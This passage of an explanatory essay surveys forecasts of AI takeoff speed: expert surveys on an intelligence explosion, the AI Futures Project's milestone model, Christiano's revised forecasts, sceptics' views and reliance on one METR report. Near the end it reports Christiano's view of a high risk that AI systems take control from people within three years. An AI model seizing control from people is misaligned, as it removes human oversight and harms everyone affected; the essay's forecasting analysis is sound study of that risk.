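| Will AI be vastly better than humans 2 years after human-level AI? | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| Will it be vastly better after 30 years? | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

Thousands of people took part in the 2023 survey, but only about 300 answered each of these questions. That is still a large enough sample that random error is a minor concern. The medians didn't change between the second survey and the third, which is puzzling because ChatGPT came out in between.

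A median can hide a lot, however. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full spread of answers on the explosion argument in 2016:

- 12 percent of respondents called it quite likely to be correct (a chance of 81 to 100 percent);
- 17 percent called it likely;
- 21 percent called it about even;
- 24 percent called it unlikely;
- 26 percent called it quite unlikely (20 percent or less).

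Researchers disagreed deeply. The median answer was "about even", but only a fifth of them chose it, which is the share each of the five answers would have received if people had chosen at random. Exactly half chose "about even" or a higher likelihood, so a few changed minds could have moved the median to "unlikely".

The wording of the question also made a large difference. In 2016, respondents gave a median 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of human-level AI, but a median 20 percent chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase in that time. For thirty years, the medians were 50 and 80 percent. These estimates can both be true, since millions of human-level machines could greatly speed up technology without being vastly better than humans. But people could cite different figures to support opposite claims about whether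 experts expect a fast takeoff.

The median answers to the explosion question, near 50 percent, and the two-year question, 10 percent, can be consistent, because a researcher could accept the argument for an explosion and still expect it to take longer than two years. In the earlier case with returns to research of 1.2, for example, progress keeps accelerating, yet software takes 30 months to become a thousand times as efficient.

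*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about the risks, the timing and even the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The paper defines an explosion as AI developing better AI, "faster and better than the last time", which results in exponential growth. But under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so two researchers who both expect a doubling every four months might answer differently depending on which part of the definition they notice.

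### How the AI Futures Project builds a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to replace this kind of guess with an explicit model. It divides takeoff into stages, each ending in a milestone:

1. An Automated Coder arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, in the definition from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
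2. A Superhuman AI Researcher can take over AI research as a whole. For this it needs "research taste", the judgement to pick ideas and experiments worth pursuing.
3. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it.

The original model estimated when the first milestone, an Automated Coder, would arrive by using METR's time horizons to estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) it would need. Suppose it needs a thousand times today's amount. If training compute grows 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency triples, effective compute grows about tenfold a year and the milestone is three years away. If AI doubles the pace of software progress, efficiency grows ninefold a year and the milestone is only two years away. The same calculation applies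 to later stages, where AI does more of the research and the intervals shrink further.

The result therefore depends heavily on who supplies the assumptions. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland share a model and read the same evidence, but before April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

Subtracting one forecast date from another can also give a misleading estimate of how long takeoff will last. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel in August 2026 that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats people at every job around 2033. Those dates are two or three years apart, but he added that once he saw AI research fully automated, he would probably expect the second milestone within a year. Five equally likely hypothetical futures show how both statements can be true.

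| Future | AI research fully automated | AI better at every job | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| B | 2029 | 2033 | 4 years |
| C | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year |
| D | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year |
| E | 2036 | 2041 | 5 years |
| Median | 2031 | 2033 | 1 year |

The median dates are two years apart, but the median interval is one year. Forecasters who publish only dates leave out the interval, which is what a government preparing for takeoff would most want to know.

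### A year and a half of changing dates

The project's best-known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to boost AI research substantially. The resulting intelligence explosion passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, a takeoff of well under a year.

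In December 2025 the group released a new model that forecast later dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that news articles about the change contained substantial errors. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, partly because events were running at roughly 65 percent of the speed in AI 2027. The August update changed little.

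METR's report had a much larger effect. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the November update, in which all the project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Together, the two November forecasts imply a very short interval between the arrival of the researcher and that of the white-collar AI. Suppose a forecaster gives the researcher a 70 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and the white-collar AI a 50 percent chance. If the white-collar AI can't arrive without the researcher, then it has a five in seven chance of arriving in 2027 if the researcher does.

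Kokotajlo has forecast well before. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write AI 2027, credits his 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like with getting most of the following years right, though the rise in AI propaganda it predicted did not happen. But he had given only about a 4 percent chance to an acceleration like the one in the recent data. This suggests that his range may have been too narrow, although events with a 4 percent chance do sometimes happen.

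This record covers only forecasts of progress up to human-level AI, because nobody has yet observed the interval from there to superintelligence.

### Christiano's forecast and his gradual view

Paul Christiano's forecasts are relevant to whether predicting a fast takeoff requires believing in a sudden jump. He runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking for himself. In November 2026, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down. In an earlier interview with Patel, also called *Paul Christiano*, he gave fairly modest forecasts of 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. The two interviews may not describe exactly the same kind of AI, but the change is very large.

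Christiano changed his view for two reasons, according to the quotations in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026). AI had become far better at research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and METR's data were consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, even after the slowdown from diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks. Christiano said that the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting progress to be slower.

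He thinks AI could make ten years of progress in one. This can happen through smooth acceleration, without a sudden jump, for example if progress starts at twice the old pace and the pace then doubles about every three months.

| Months from the start | Pace, compared with the old one | Progress so far, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 0 |
| 3 | 4 times | 0.7 |
| 6 | 8 times | 2.1 |
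| 9 | 15 times | 4.8 |
| 12 | 29 times | 10 |

Every system on this curve is only slightly better than the one before it, which is consistent with Christiano's 2018 argument for gradual progress, but more than half of the ten years' progress comes in the last three months. For that to happen, the pace would have to keep doubling all year, and METR has measured roughly one doubling so far.

The forecast fits less well with the economic half of his old view, that somewhat weaker AI would transform the economy first. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output began doubling every year soon afterwards, the world economy would already have to be growing by about 19 percent a year for the takeoff to count as slow under his economic test. It is growing much more slowly than that. Patel's interview included a discussion of why AI revenue growth was slowing while AI progress had doubled.

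Christiano is still describing a continuous takeoff, but one that would probably count as fast by his own economic test. Years ago, he reportedly gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His remark to Patel that the transition was very unlikely to look smooth is about how society would cope, so it is compatible with smooth progress in AI.

In his lectures the same month, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years, with most of it after the next six to twelve months. He also said that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases could supply the probability of such a takeover, so any number was a subjective opinion.

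BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the comparison behind much of Christiano's forecast. He argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if progress in machine learning sped up in the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

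### The sceptics

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, debated Kokotajlo later that month. They disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

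Both men thought the difference was not huge, and they are right as far as deciding whether to prepare, because a one-in-five chance of something this disruptive within about two years would justify a great deal of preparation. The difference matters more for the theory of takeoff, because Erdil's most likely future includes more than a decade of people working alongside machines.

Naam disputes the extrapolations themselves, pointing out that some influential forecasts imply that by next year AI will be handling tasks that take people years. But inside OpenAI, the length of the real research tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or METR's chart would predict. This evidence covers only four months at one company. Still, automating these tasks would drive an intelligence explosion, so forecasters need a better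 reason to set them aside than that benchmark scores are easier to extrapolate.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the claimed progress. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He calls it "totally wrong" to think that such a model could already automate all white-collar work.

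The AI Futures Project forecasts a short interval between an automated researcher and an AI that can do every office job. The real interval may be longer, because an AI might improve training methods brilliantly and still be unable to learn how a particular hospital or law firm works. If so, the interval depends on how soon the automated researchers fix this, and the forecast in effect assumes they would do so in months.

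### How many forecasts rest on one report

Lifland and his colleagues called METR's report the single biggest source for their November update, and Christiano cited it as one of his two reasons. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". These forecasts moved the same way at nearly the same time, but they may not be independent confirmation of one another because they are all linked to METR.

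These forecasts are much closer to one piece of evidence that several people have read than to independent estimates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the forecasters as a small world, noting that Cotra and Christiano are married, and says that even within this community most people expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the report, so most of the people revising their forecasts can't check it. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra called for far more and better concrete evidence.

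METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace is wide enough to change the forecasts considerably. Work that used to take three years would take 28 months at the low end and 12 at the high end, assuming no further acceleration.

If the low figure of a 1.3-fold speed-up is right and AI accounts for 80 percent of it, AI makes Anthropic only about 1.2 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had already expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so that result would have been little reason to change a forecast. A forecaster who moved their median by three years has therefore put a lot of weight on METR's central estimate.

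Zvi thinks people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, because the companies had been saying the same thing in public. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that others now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. The companies' statements add less independent support than they seem to, because METR's evidence came largely from one of those companies. Christiano's evidence from mathematics is more useful here, because outsiders can check a proof without access to a laboratory.

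### People in the forecasts

None of the survey questions above was about augmented groups of people. Müller and Bostrom asked when machine intelligence would surpass every human, and AI Impacts asked about AI systems doing research. Respondents who expected people with better networks or implants to become vastly more capable first could not record that view, so the surveys provide no evidence about whether researchers consider this route likely.

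The AI Futures Project's milestones imply a forecast about human-AI teams. At the first milestone, the Automated Coder, a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, which means that AI alone is better than people alone. In chess, people kept helping programs for roughly 15 years after that point. People may likewise still help an Automated Coder by supplying the research taste it lacks. They stop being useful to the team around the second milestone, when AI no longer needs their judgement either.

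That would happen in AI research by the end of 2027, according to the project's November forecast. People might remain formally in charge for longer. Christiano told BetaKit that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so they would have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems' work.
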